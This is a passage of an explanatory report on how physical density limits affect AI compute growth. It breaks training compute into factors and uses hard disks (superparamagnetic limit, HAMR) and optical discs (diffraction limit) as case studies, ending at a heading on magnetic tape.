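# Physical density and material limits on hardware scaling for AI compute

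## What hardware limits have to do with AI progress

Training a modern AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. This arithmetic and the capacity to do it are both called compute. The compute used for leading models has grown several-fold a year since at least 2018, partly because each generation of chip packs more transistors, which are tiny switches, into each square millimetre. Transistors are made of atoms, so they can't keep shrinking forever, and some other computer parts, such as hard disks, already improve more slowly than they used to. If computer parts stop getting denser, will AI compute stop growing too?

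AI progress need not slow when hardware density stops increasing, because density is one of several factors behind it and the others can grow without it. How long the others can compensate depends on how much each has contributed so far and on what eventually stops its growth.

### Training compute as a product

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, write it as a product of four terms:

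training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed used × training time

Speed per chip here means the peak rate on the manufacturer's data sheet. Real training runs fall well short of it, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues put the achieved share of peak speed at 20 to 60 per cent for language models.

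*Estimation*, a guide to how the research organisation Epoch AI counts FLOP, applies the formula to ImageGPT, a 2020 image model. Training it took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. The V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, so at an assumed 30 per cent of peak, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The largest known AI data centre in late 2026 has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, a later Nvidia model roughly eight times as fast as the V100. Running at 40 per cent of peak for 100 days, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than half a million times the ImageGPT figure.

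Training compute is the product of four factors, so its growth rate is the product of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that, for leading models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and speed per chip 1.41×. The fourth factor, the share of chip speed actually used, rose perhaps 1.1× a year, though only 22 models had usable figures. The three better-measured rates multiply to about 3.6× a year, a little under the 4.2× that Epoch AI gets by tracking total compute directly. Gaps in the records explain the difference.

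If speed per chip had stopped improving in 2018 and nothing else had changed, training compute would still have grown by between 2.6× and 3× a year. Over eight years, the slower growth would have compounded to a shortfall of about sixteen-fold. This assumes developers would have bought the same number of chips, but they might have bought more to compensate, or fewer because each was worse value.

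The other terms have ceilings too. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run uses, cannot exceed 100 per cent. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 per cent typical, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of only two or three. Training time is closer to its limit. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and on current trends frontier models, the most advanced of their day, will reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Only the number of chips has no obvious ceiling of its own, but cost and electricity use rise in direct proportion to it.

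### What makes a chip faster

Speed per chip is itself a product:

speed per chip = transistors per unit of area × chip area × clock speed × operations per transistor per clock tick

Clock speed is the number of steps the chip takes each second. The last term depends on how well the designers arrange the transistors and on numerical precision, the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, so halving the precision roughly doubles the number of calculations the chip can do each second.

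Moore's law, the best-known regularity in computing, concerns only the first two terms. It is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is not a law of nature, as Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject concedes, and keeping to it has been difficult in recent generations. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, had originally put the doubling time at one year. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) analyzed the sources of the growth in components per chip, which had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had made room for about 32 times as many components in a given area. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to the cleverness of circuit and device designers, who had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on isolating components from each other.

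Moore thought clever design could increase the number of components per chip by at most another factor of four. As that contribution shrank, he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. The familiar two-year version of Moore's law therefore already reflects a slowdown, which happened because one source of growth ran out while the others continued.

Miniaturisation accounts for even less of the progress in AI chips. NVIDIA's conference keynote *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) breaks down a decade of improvements that made the company's chips about 1,000 times faster at running trained models. Shorter number formats account for a factor of about 16. Complex instructions, which each trigger a block of matrix arithmetic instead of a single operation, account for about 12.5. Manufacturing improvements over four generations of smaller transistors account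 for about 2.5. Most of the remaining factor of two came from skipping multiplications by zero.

The 2.5 is only a rough guide, since it relies on a vendor's peak figures and the categories overlap. The circuits that execute complex instructions take up room, which a denser process supplied. Still, the newest hardware shows the same broad pattern. Nvidia's Rubin chip has about 62 per cent more transistors than its predecessor, Blackwell, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Its peak speed on 4-bit numbers is five times Blackwell's, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Each transistor therefore delivers about three times as much arithmetic per second at the quoted peak speeds.

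Design improvements may not keep AI hardware advancing after miniaturisation ends. Reduced numerical precision was the largest source of gains in Nvidia's breakdown, and it may well run out before density improvements do. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes this source as nearly exhausted, since common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room to go lower.

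### How fast compute is growing now

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives three growth rates that serve as the baseline for any argument about a slowdown.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
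| AI chip performance per dollar (price-performance) | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 |

Price-performance is the rate most closely tied to hardware, and it is by far the slowest. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power sold by the 1.49-fold annual growth in price-performance gives annual spending growth of about 1.7-fold. This estimate is rough because the periods do not quite match, but it means that higher spending has recently contributed more to the growth in computing power than better chips have.

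Training runs have been growing faster than the supply of new chips (top two rows). This is possible while runs get longer or use a larger share of existing chips, but it cannot continue indefinitely. Supply growth has already slowed from roughly 6× in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. It may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the apparent slowdown statistically insignificant and notes that it may reflect a lull before Rubin sales appear in the figures.

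### Why a slowdown would matter

Compute gets this much attention because of scaling laws, measured regularities by which a model's prediction error falls as its compute, data or size increases. For a language model the error, or loss, reflects how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The standard starting point gives the loss L in terms of the number of parameters P (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens D (the pieces of text it trains on):

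L = E + A·P^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. Training costs about 6 × P × D operations. If a developer divides a fixed budget C between size and data in the best proportion, the formula collapses into a power law in compute alone:

L ≈ E + K·C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α + β)

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, illustrates how error falls as compute grows, using a scaling exponent of κ = 0.063. With that value, ten times the compute removes about 13.5 per cent of the error above the irreducible floor. Removing another 13.5 per cent of what remains takes another tenfold increase. Equal proportional improvements therefore need equal multiples of compute, and halving the error above the floor would take about 60,000 times the compute.

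A steady pace of improvement therefore requires exponential growth in compute. If compute grows 5× a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, and at 2.5× a year it takes 30. In Lu's limiting case, efficiency never improves and the power budget never grows, so total compute grows by the same fixed amount each year. Starting from one year's worth, the first tenfold increase takes nine years and the next takes ninety.

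Lu concludes that continued scaling requires repeated doublings of efficiency. That follows directly if budgets are fixed, but the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. Higher spending can substitute for better hardware for as long as somebody is willing to pay. Lu allows for this but considers it more difficult.

Prediction error is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues point out that better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. They add that the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened as developers gain more from letting models reason at length during use. A hardware slowdown would affect those methods too, since they also use compute, but the scaling law above does not measure by how much.

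### Four kinds of limit

People who say a technology is near its limit can mean very different things, and asking what would have to change for the limit to move helps show which they mean.

Nothing could remove a limit set by physical law. A working transistor cannot be smaller than an atom, and a device cannot store less charge than one electron carries. Moore named both constraints in 1975 and correctly judged that the industry was still far from them.

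A limit can also apply to only one device or material. The densest chip in Moore's 1975 data was a charge-coupled device, a memory that passes packets of charge along a row of electrodes. It needed no contacts to the components inside the array, so little wasted space was left to remove, which is why Moore expected clever design to increase density by only a factor of four. But that bound applied to packing components at a given line width, and density kept rising as lines became finer.

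Manufacturing imposes limits that have little to do with how the finished device works. The machine that prints a chip's pattern with light can expose only a certain area at once, which caps the size of a single piece of silicon, or die. NVIDIA says the dies in Rubin are already at this cap. To get around it, the company joined two dies in one package with a fast link, so that they operate as one chip.

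Cost is often the first limit reached. Moore's law, as originally stated in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), concerned the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. Adding components spread the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them, until so many chips came out faulty that the cost per component rose again. In 1965 the cheapest point was about 50 components per chip. Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to making every chip work and thought it depended on how much engineering effort the savings would justify. A cost limit moves whenever someone finds it worth paying to move it, but it can also stop progress early if a further improvement is possible and no customer will cover the price.

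Users want a computer to store data or perform operations at an acceptable price, and none of these limits acts directly on that service. When a device plateaus, meaning its rate of improvement falls lastingly, the service can keep improving because buyers can add more units, designers can improve another factor that contributes to the service, or a different device can take over the job. Buyers added more units during a brief stall in AI chips. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only about 6 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024. Over the same period, quarterly spending on the chips in its sample rose from about $3.8 billion to about $27 billion, and the computing power sold surged.

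That stall lasted about eighteen months, until a new generation of chips ended it. A permanent stall would be harder to overcome by spending more. If chip speed doesn't double, using twice as many chips instead doubles both the hardware bill and the electricity use, at around 1,000 watts per chip. The service could keep growing after the device stopped improving, but how fast it grew would then depend on budgets, factories and power supply.

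## Hard disks and the limit on the size of a magnetic bit

Hard disks have already been through a long stall of this kind. From the 1950s until about 2010, disk makers increased the number of bits per square inch by roughly 40 per cent a year. Growth then fell to a few per cent a year and stayed there for more than a decade, largely because the magnetic grains that hold the data could not get much smaller without losing it. Drives still gained capacity in those years. Density began rising faster again in 2024 with a new recording method, about six years later than engineers expected in 2016.

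### How a disk stores a bit

A hard disk drive contains a stack of spinning platters with a thin magnetic film on each side. The film is made of tiny crystals called grains, each a little under 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. Each grain acts as a small magnet with two stable directions. An electromagnet called the write head passes just above the surface and writes a bit by magnetizing a patch of grains in the same direction. A sensor called the read head later detects that direction.

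A bit needs several grains because their shapes are irregular. The border between two bits follows the uneven edges of the grains, which the read head picks up as noise. The irregularities average out when each bit has many grains, but with only a few the noise can overwhelm the signal. Increasing areal density, the number of bits per unit of surface, beyond a certain point therefore requires smaller grains.

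### How long a grain keeps its direction

Reversing a grain takes energy, and heat supplies energy at random. The amount needed is K_uV, where V is the grain's volume and K_u, the anisotropy constant, measures how strongly the material resists reversal. A typical thermal jolt has an energy of about kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The average time before heat reverses a grain is

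τ = τ₀ exp(K_uV/kT)

Here τ₀ is the average time between jolts that might reverse the grain. *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (2012) puts the rate of such attempts at 10⁹ to 10¹² per second. At the slowest of those rates τ₀ is 10⁻⁹ seconds, and the formula gives these lifetimes:

| K_uV/kT | Average time before heat reverses the grain |
|---|---|
| 60 | 3.6 billion years |
| 40 | 7.5 years |
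| 25 | 72 seconds |

A grain's average lifetime depends exponentially on the ratio of its energy barrier to thermal energy, so a small reduction in size can shorten the lifetime enormously. If a grain with a ratio of 60 is shrunk by 10 per cent in each dimension, using the same material, its volume falls by 27 per cent, the ratio drops to about 44, and the average lifetime falls from 3.6 billion years to about 300 years. Shrinking the original grain by 20 per cent reduces its lifetime to about six hours. The superparamagnetic limit is the size below which heat alone can flip a grain and erase what it stores.

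Disk designers want data to last at least ten years and, according to *Thermally induced error* (2011), usually require a ratio above 60. At a ratio of 40, a grain lasts seven and a half years on average, so about three-quarters of the grains would flip within ten years. Raising the ratio to 60 reduces that to about three in a billion. The margin also protects grains that are smaller than average. Uncertainty about τ₀ matters much less, because even if τ₀ were a thousand times shorter, raising the ratio from 60 to 67 would make up the difference.

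### Small, stable and writable grains

An engineer can shrink a grain and keep it stable by choosing a material with a higher K_u. Halving a grain's diameter cuts its volume to an eighth, so K_u has to rise eightfold. Materials with much higher anisotropy exist, but the field needed to reverse a grain rises with K_u, and the magnetic materials in the write head's tip can produce only a limited field. Smaller bits also need a smaller write head, which generally produces a weaker field.

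Magnetic recording has three conflicting requirements, which engineers call the magnetic recording trilemma. *Impact of intergrain spin transfer torques due to huge thermal gradients* (2017) lists them: each bit needs enough grains for a clean signal, the grains need enough anisotropy to stay stable, and the head must be able to produce the field needed to write them. With a given head and recording method, doing better on any one requirement makes at least one of the others harder to meet.

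Density kept rising after grain size reached its limit, because each bit could use fewer grains. According to *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014), thermal instability first became noticeable at a grain diameter of just under 10 nanometres and a density of 35 gigabits per square inch. Density then rose another twentyfold with no further reduction in grain size. A bit at 35 gigabits per square inch covers about 18,000 square nanometres, which is room for around 200 such grains, while a bit at twenty times that density has room for about ten.

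Manufacturers could use so few grains per bit because they made the grains more uniform and designed heads with stronger, sharper fields. Slides by Anderson (2009) of the disk maker Seagate show that disks had already passed one earlier estimate of the maximum density, "Charap's limit". But cutting the number of grains per bit from 200 to ten left little room for further reductions.

### Density from 1956 to 2023

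IBM's first disk drive, the RAMAC of 1956, stored 100 bits per inch of track and had 20 tracks per inch of radius, for a density of 2,000 bits per square inch. The later figures below come from the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in* and *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*, and from Scientific American's *Kryder's Law*.

| Year | Bits per square inch | Average growth per year since the previous row |
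|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 2,000 | – |
| 1971 | 780,000 | 49% |
| 1990 | about 100 million | 29% |
| 2005 | 110 billion | 60% |
| 2014 | 1 trillion | 28% |
| 2023 | about 1.2 trillion | 2% |

Better read heads drove much of the surge in density after 1990. Older heads relied on the current that a passing bit induced in a coil. Magnetoresistive heads use a material whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, so they can detect the weaker signal from a smaller bit. Anderson's slides give a growth rate of about 100 per cent a year during the fastest phase and 40 per cent before and after it.

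Sources differ on when the slowdown began. The museum dates it to about 2010, and slides by Decad (2013) of IBM show no change in density over the previous two years. Yet The Register (2008) had reported densities of 250 to 380 gigabits, so reaching a terabit in 2014 still took average growth of 17 to 26 per cent a year. Density changed very little after that. Tom's Hardware reported that it had stayed at around 1.1 terabits for several years and that manufacturers had stopped listing the figure in their specifications.

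### Kryder's law and the forecast for 2020

Scientific American named the trend in 2005 after Mark Kryder, then Seagate's chief technology officer. Density had risen about a thousandfold in fifteen years, or doubled every 18 months. Kryder knew that bits were becoming unstable and was developing ways around this. He expected disks to reach a terabit per square inch in about six more years, but they took nine.

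A longer-term forecast was much less accurate. In *After Hard Drives* (2009), Kryder and Kim compared disks with technologies that might replace them by 2020. They assumed that density would keep growing at about 40 per cent a year, slower than in the recent surge and close to the average since 1956. At that rate, a drive with two 2.5-inch platters would hold about 40 terabytes (TB) in 2020 and cost about $40. A news report on the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), gave the capacity as more than 14 TB.

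Both figures were far too high. A 2.5-inch platter has about eight square inches of recording surface across both sides, so at 1.1 terabits per square inch, two platters hold a little over 2 TB. The price forecast was too low by a similar factor. It predicted 40 TB for $40, or $1 per terabyte, but conventional drives cost about $27 per terabyte in 2020, according to an article quoted in *Storage Media Update* (Rosenthal, 2020). David Rosenthal is an engineer who writes about the cost of long-term data storage.

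Most of the forecast's error came from compounding. Growth of 40 per cent a year for eleven years multiplies density by 40, but actual density rose only three- or fourfold. Halfway through that period, The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) noted that 2.5-inch platters held about 500 GB and would have to reach 20 TB within six years. That would have required growth of about 85 per cent a year, faster than the average during the surge. Kryder and Kim's main conclusion still held, because disks in 2020 were much cheaper per terabyte than flash memory.

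Projections based on the surge itself were even less accurate. The 2016 essay *Where's My Petabyte Disk Drive?* revisits its author's 2002 projection that, if the trend of the previous five years continued, 120 GB drives would grow to 120 TB by about 2012. On the same trend, drives would have reached about a petabyte (1,000 TB) by 2016, but the largest drives that year held 10 TB.

### Upright grains, overlapping tracks and more platters

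Until the mid-2000s, the magnetisation of each bit lay flat in the plane of the disk. Perpendicular recording stands it upright. A soft magnetic layer under the recording film draws the head's field straight down through the grains, and the stronger field can write to a more stable material. Kryder predicted in 2005 that the method would reach 400 or 500 gigabits per square inch within four years, and Anderson, in slides from 2009, expected it to reach its limit somewhere between 500 gigabits and a terabit. Perpendicular recording therefore raised the limit to about ten times the 110 gigabits per square inch of 2005.

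Shingled recording fits tracks closer together by overlapping them like tiles on a roof. A write head has to be fairly wide to produce enough field, but a read head can follow a much narrower track, so each new track can cover part of the previous one and leave exposed only a strip wide enough to read. Rewriting one track damages its neighbour, so drives group tracks into bands and may have to rewrite a whole band to change a small part of it.

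Khan's conference slides, *SMR and HAMR Advancing HDD Areal Density* (2025), give an example in which changing 4 kilobytes forces the drive to rewrite 64 megabytes, about 16,000 times as much. The slides also cite a geometrical model in which shingling multiplies density by 2.25 to 2.5. Actual products gain far less. According to Western Digital's *The HAMR Future*, the company sells a drive that holds 30 TB with ordinary tracks and 40 TB with overlapping ones, so shingling adds a third.

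Extra read heads also increase density, but only slightly. In *HAMR ADC CMR and SMR with MSMR-2R/3R Gain*, Granz, Erden and colleagues tested shingled tracks at Seagate and found that combining two readings of the same track raised density by 4.5 per cent, while adding a third brought the gain to 7.4 per cent.

Filling drives with helium increased their capacity without increasing density. Helium is much lighter than air, so it drags on the spinning platters and disturbs them less, which lets makers pack them closer together. The first helium drives shipped in 2013. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest drives went from 10 TB in 2016 to 20 TB in 2021, and that makers had recently raised the platter count from seven to nine. Capacity doubled, but the two extra platters account for only a factor of 1.3. The rest must have come from slightly larger platters, more efficient use of their surface,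 and whatever density growth remained.

Makers can add platters only until the case is full. The standard 3.5-inch case now holds ten or eleven, so one more, if it fit, would add only about 10 per cent to capacity. Each added platter also needs two more heads, so adding platters lowers the cost per terabyte much less than putting more bits on each platter. Tom Coughlin, a storage consultant quoted in AIwire (2014), warned that helium could make room for only a limited number of extra disks.

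### Writing with heat

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) removes the trilemma's conflict between stability and writability by heating each spot as it is written. A magnetic material loses nearly all its magnetism above its Curie temperature, and it resists reversal much less as it approaches that point. HAMR drives can therefore use a grain material that is too stable for an ordinary write head. A laser in the head heats the spot for less than a nanosecond, the head sets its magnetic direction while it is hot, and the spot becomes stable again as it cools.

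The idea is older than most of the computer industry. Engineers at the electronics company RCA filed a patent on the basic principle in 1954. According to the Computer History Museum, Seagate began work in the late 1990s, showed a prototype in 2012, exhibited the technology at a trade show in January 2019 and gave qualification samples to selected customers only in 2022. It launched its first commercial HAMR range, Mozaic, in January 2024, according to Seagate's *What difference does areal density make?*

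Forecasts kept placing the technology a few years away. The 2014 figure below is Coughlin's estimate, reported by AIwire and based on an industry roadmap that included HAMR and other new methods. The 2016 estimate comes from Duke University course slides, and the 2023 figure is a Seagate target that the museum recorded.

| Forecast made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 100 TB drives possible by 2025 | Seagate introduced a 36 TB drive in January 2025 |
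| 2016 | HAMR drives in 2018 | Commercial launch in January 2024 |
| 2023 | 50 TB drives by 2026 | 44 TB in late 2026, with 50 TB due to ship in 2028 |

Much of the difficulty was in manufacturing. Western Digital says HAMR requires glass platters, eleven per drive in its design, and a laser with its optics on each of the 22 heads. Each laser has to survive years of use in a data centre. The company decided that the extra capacity would outweigh the added cost and reliability risk only at about 40 TB and above, and it kept improving its ordinary heads in the meantime.

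HAMR also moves the physical limit without removing it. As a hot grain cools, the head's field must align the grain's magnetization before its direction becomes fixed, but thermal fluctuations can leave it pointing the wrong way. The field has a weaker effect on smaller grains, so these errors become more common as grains shrink. A disk could therefore be too dense to write accurately even if its data would be stable once written.

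Bit-patterned media could increase density further by storing each bit on a separate island of film instead of across several irregular grains. *Bit Patterned Magnetic Recording* (2015) estimates that thermal stability would limit such disks to 2 or 3 terabits per square inch without heat assistance. Published estimates of the limit with heat assistance range from 4 to 20 terabits per square inch. No manufacturer sells these disks yet.

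### Drives on sale in late 2026 and what comes next

Seagate's largest drive holds 44 TB on ten platters, or 4.4 TB each. The company no longer emphasises density per square inch, but it can be estimated from a laboratory record reported by Granz and colleagues, in which 3.7 terabits per square inch corresponded to about 6.5 TB per platter. By that ratio, the 44 TB drive stores about 2.5 terabits per square inch. Seagate's first drive to reach one terabit per square inch, in 2014, is a fair comparison because both drives are shingled. Density grew by an average of 8 per cent a year between the two.

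Western Digital's current 40 TB drive uses ePMR, a variant of perpendicular recording that improves writing by passing an electric current through the tip of the write head, without a laser. Each of its eleven platters holds about 3.6 TB, or roughly 2.1 terabits per square inch with shingling. Seagate puts the limit of perpendicular recording at 3 TB per platter, but it had good reason to describe the older method as finished, since it was selling the replacement. Western Digital has already passed the 3 TB figure and plans to extend the method to 60 TB drives.

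Both companies are developing 5 TB platters. Seagate will begin testing a 50 TB drive with customers in late 2027 and start shipping it in 2028, according to 华商网's *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026). 鲍's *希捷电话会* (2026) reported from Seagate's October earnings call that progress towards 5 TB platters was better than expected, with 6 TB to follow fairly soon. Western Digital plans to ship its first HAMR drives in volume in the first half of 2027, according to 鲍's *西部数据电话会*. It expects to begin customer testing of a model with eleven 5 TB platters in the second half. The company puts the eventual reach of HAMR at 100 TB or more.

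The next one or two increases in density look achievable, because laboratory equipment has already exceeded them. Granz and colleagues see no fundamental physical barrier to densities above 3.5 terabits per square inch, about 1.4 times what Seagate ships today. Projections beyond that differ. Western Digital cites an industry forecast of about 20 per cent growth a year with HAMR, which would raise density from 2.5 terabits to 10 by about 2034. Khan's slides show 4 terabits in 2028 and 10 only in 2040, or growth of 8 per cent a year after 2028. Even the 2028 figure looks early, since a 5 TB platter needs only about 2.8 terabits.

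Experiments at Western Digital support the slower projection. For *Measured and Modeled responses for Heat Assisted Magnetic Recording*, Wood, Goode and colleagues used a HAMR drive to write test patterns at magnetic densities from 1 to 10 terabits per square inch. The signal weakened gradually as density increased, but at 10 terabits per square inch, noise from the grains completely swamped it. The researchers describe that density as a very distant goal for working drives.

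### Physics and money

Rosenthal argues that progress becomes slower and more expensive as a technology approaches its physical limits. Each recording method improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. In the past, a new method was usually ready when the old one levelled off, so the overall trend looked like a steady exponential. Recent methods have improved much more slowly. In 2020, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) had still made no impact on the mass market, although it had been expected soon for ten years.

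According to Rosenthal, cost per byte fell quickly until floods in Thailand disrupted disk production in 2011, stayed flat for a time and then fell much more slowly. In the four years before 2020, manufacturers reduced it through savings that did not depend on smaller bits. A chart he used in 2014 showed the price of disk storage at about seven times what it would have been if the earlier rate of decline had continued.

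The history of HAMR supports his view that money mattered as well as physics. Seagate had a working prototype twelve years before it had a commercial product, so physics did not prevent denser disks during that time. Western Digital waited until it judged the trade-off worthwhile. Kryder remarked in 2009 that companies tended to invest in the technologies they knew best, which were not necessarily those with the most potential.

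Still, the physical limit and the cost of getting around it are hard to separate as causes of the plateau. Putting a laser in every head adds cost, but disk makers face that cost only because an ordinary head cannot write to small grains that are sufficiently stable. The superparamagnetic limit explains why density levelled off with cheaper, conventional heads. The plateau lasted so long because laser heads were expensive and unreliable, and more money or a bigger market might have shortened it. It is unclear by how much, since much of the delay was spent making the lasers last, and more spending does not always speed up that work.

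### Bytes shipped

Total storage shipped is the product of density and the area of disk surface manufactured, so it can grow even when density does not. According to Decad's slides, which use this identity, density did not change in the two years to 2013, and manufacturers only marginally increased the area of disk they produced. Bytes shipped must therefore have barely grown. In the following years, manufacturers put more platters into each drive, and capacity per drive rose much faster than density.

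Mellor (2026), in *Seagate HAMRing customers*, reports that Seagate shipped 218 exabytes (218 million TB) in the quarter to mid-2026, 34 per cent more than a year earlier. Data centres received about nine-tenths of this, and Seagate said that shipments to cloud customers had risen every quarter for three years. By July, HAMR drives made up 40 per cent of Seagate's shipments of high-capacity data-centre drives, so density contributed to the growth. Western Digital grew without HAMR. Its revenue rose 55 per cent in the year to the autumn of 2026 and its average price per terabyte rose 28 per cent, which implies that it shipped about a fifth more bytes.

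Buyers are paying more per terabyte even though density is growing faster than it has for years, so denser disks do not guarantee cheaper storage. Makers have sold most of their output years ahead. *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (Shilov, 2026) reports that most of Seagate's drives are committed through 2028. Seagate's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 37 to 52 per cent in the year to mid-2026.

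Neither company plans to respond by building many more drives. Seagate plans to keep capital spending between 4 and 6 per cent of revenue and to increase the bytes it ships to data centres by about 25 per cent a year, mainly through higher density. Western Digital has also ruled out adding capacity to make more drives. If HAMR is delayed again, the supply of storage will grow more slowly unless the companies decide to build factories after all.

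## Optical discs and magnetic tape

Hard disk density grew more slowly once the magnetic grains could not get much smaller. Optical disc density is limited by how small a spot a lens can focus light to, and it has barely risen since Blu-ray went on sale in 2006. Magnetic tape relies on the same physics as hard disks, but each bit on tape still covers about a hundred times the area of a bit on a hard disk, so there is plenty of room to shrink it. Tape has kept getting denser, though more slowly than its makers planned.

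### The smallest mark that light can read

An optical disc stores data as a spiral of tiny marks. On a factory-pressed disc, the marks are pits in a reflective layer. A lens focuses a laser onto the spiral, and a sensor picks up the change in reflected light where a pit begins or ends. If the laser spot covers several pit edges at once, their signals blur together.

Because light is a wave, even a perfect lens spreads it over a small area. The diffraction limit is the smallest spot a given lens can make with light of a given wavelength:

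spot width ≈ λ / (2 × NA)

Here λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures the width of the cone of light the lens focuses. In air, NA equals the sine of half the cone's angle. A shorter wavelength or a wider cone gives a smaller spot, which lets marks shrink in both length and width, so density grows as (NA/λ)².

| Format | Wavelength | Aperture | Density expected from optics (CD = 1) | Capacity of one layer | Capacity (CD = 1) |
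|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 780 nm | 0.45 | 1 | 0.68 GB | 1 |
| DVD | 650 nm | 0.60 | 2.6 | 4.7 GB | 7 |
| Blu-ray | 405 nm | 0.85 | 13 | 25 GB | 37 |

From CD to Blu-ray, capacity grew about 2.7 times as much as expected from the optics, and nearly all of that extra gain came in the step from CD to DVD. From DVD to Blu-ray, capacity grew by a factor of 5.3, close to the 5.2 expected from the optics.

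Part of the DVD's extra gain came from tighter margins. The CD's designers had been cautious, with pits at least 0.83 micrometres long on tracks 1.6 micrometres apart. The DVD cut these to 0.40 and 0.74 micrometres, which shrank the area by a factor of 4.5, whereas better optics alone would have allowed 2.6. Most of the rest came from more efficient coding. About 42 per cent of the bits on a DVD carry the user's data, compared with about 28 per cent on a CD-ROM. The other bits correct errors or keep the pits from becoming too short to read.

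Each generation of optical disc has left less margin above the resolution limit of the lens. A lens cannot resolve a repeating pattern finer than λ/(2 × NA). The finest pattern on a CD is about 1.9 times that size, compared with 1.5 times on a DVD and only 1.25 times on a Blu-ray disc. A later version of Blu-ray raised capacity per layer by a third by using patterns slightly finer than the limit, with the drive working out the shortest marks from the blurred signal.

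### Why Blu-ray has no denser successor

Light with a wavelength much shorter than Blu-ray's 405 nanometres is ultraviolet, which the plastics in a disc absorb and which makes them deteriorate. The aperture cannot increase much either, because it is a sine and cannot exceed 1. Raising it from Blu-ray's 0.85 to 1 would increase density by a factor of 1.4. Even with an aperture of 1, repeating the fivefold gain from DVD to Blu-ray would require a wavelength of about 210 nanometres. Lithography, which prints chips and obeys the same optics, does use such light, but its lenses and lasers are too expensive for a film player.

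Wide apertures also make a player less tolerant of a tilted disc. Designers compensated by moving the data closer to the surface, from 1.2 millimetres deep on a CD to 0.1 on Blu-ray. Laboratories have built lenses with an effective aperture above 1, but these must sit within a few tens of nanometres of the disc, a gap smaller than a speck of dust. The limit that stopped Blu-ray therefore applies to cheap plastic discs read through air.

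Stacking recording layers adds capacity without requiring a smaller spot, but the upper layers have to let light through to the lower ones. If each layer passes 70 per cent of the light, the light used to read the fourth layer crosses the three above it twice, and only 12 per cent of it survives. Pioneer demonstrated a 16-layer disc holding 400 GB in 2008, but commercial Blu-ray discs stopped at four layers.

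Cost was probably the bigger obstacle. The IBM slides *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017) point out that manufacturers process each optical layer separately, so a disc with three layers on each side holds twice as much as a one-sided disc at close to twice the cost. Recording on the ridges between grooves as well as in the grooves would raise density by about half and bring a one-time 30 per cent reduction in cost per bit, but it would also cause more errors.

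Sony and Panasonic used both methods in Archival Disc, a 300 GB format for long-term storage that they announced in 2014. Sony packed the discs into cartridges for data centres. Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) report in *Data Storage Trends*, a talk from IBM's tape division, that the third generation of these cartridges ended in 2023.

Demand for higher-capacity film discs ran out before engineers needed a new way to increase capacity. A 4K film fits on a Blu-ray disc with two or three layers, and TechRadar's *If Blu-ray has a successor*, based on interviews with the Blu-ray Disc Association and equipment makers, describes an 8K disc as "a technical feat in search of a problem to solve". The mass audience has moved to streaming, although Spider's Web's *Blu-ray miał umrzeć. Tymczasem sprzedaż wystrzeliła o 10 tys. procent* (2026) finds that discs are attracting more customers in a niche market.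 In October 2026 Sony reportedly dropped its last standalone 4K player with no plans to replace it, according to AV Club's *Sony's abandonment of physical media might be coming for 4K Blu-ray players*.

Streaming can't explain how discs fared in archives, where they competed with tape for a growing amount of data. Fontana and colleagues found that Blu-ray's cost per bit did not fall between 2008 and 2016, while tape's fell 19 per cent a year. Archives might have bought a denser disc at the same price, so the optical limit and the cost of extra layers did matter in this market.

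Glass could avoid the problem with plastic because a laser can write many layers inside a single block. *The Future of Tape* (Lantz, 2024) reports that Microsoft had stored about 6 TB in a sheet 12 centimetres square, but that the writing laser costs about $100,000. Lauhoff and Shahidi expect no viable alternative to tape, disk and flash memory within ten years. All three work on tape at IBM, so they are not neutral judges of competing technologies.

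### Why tape bits are so large

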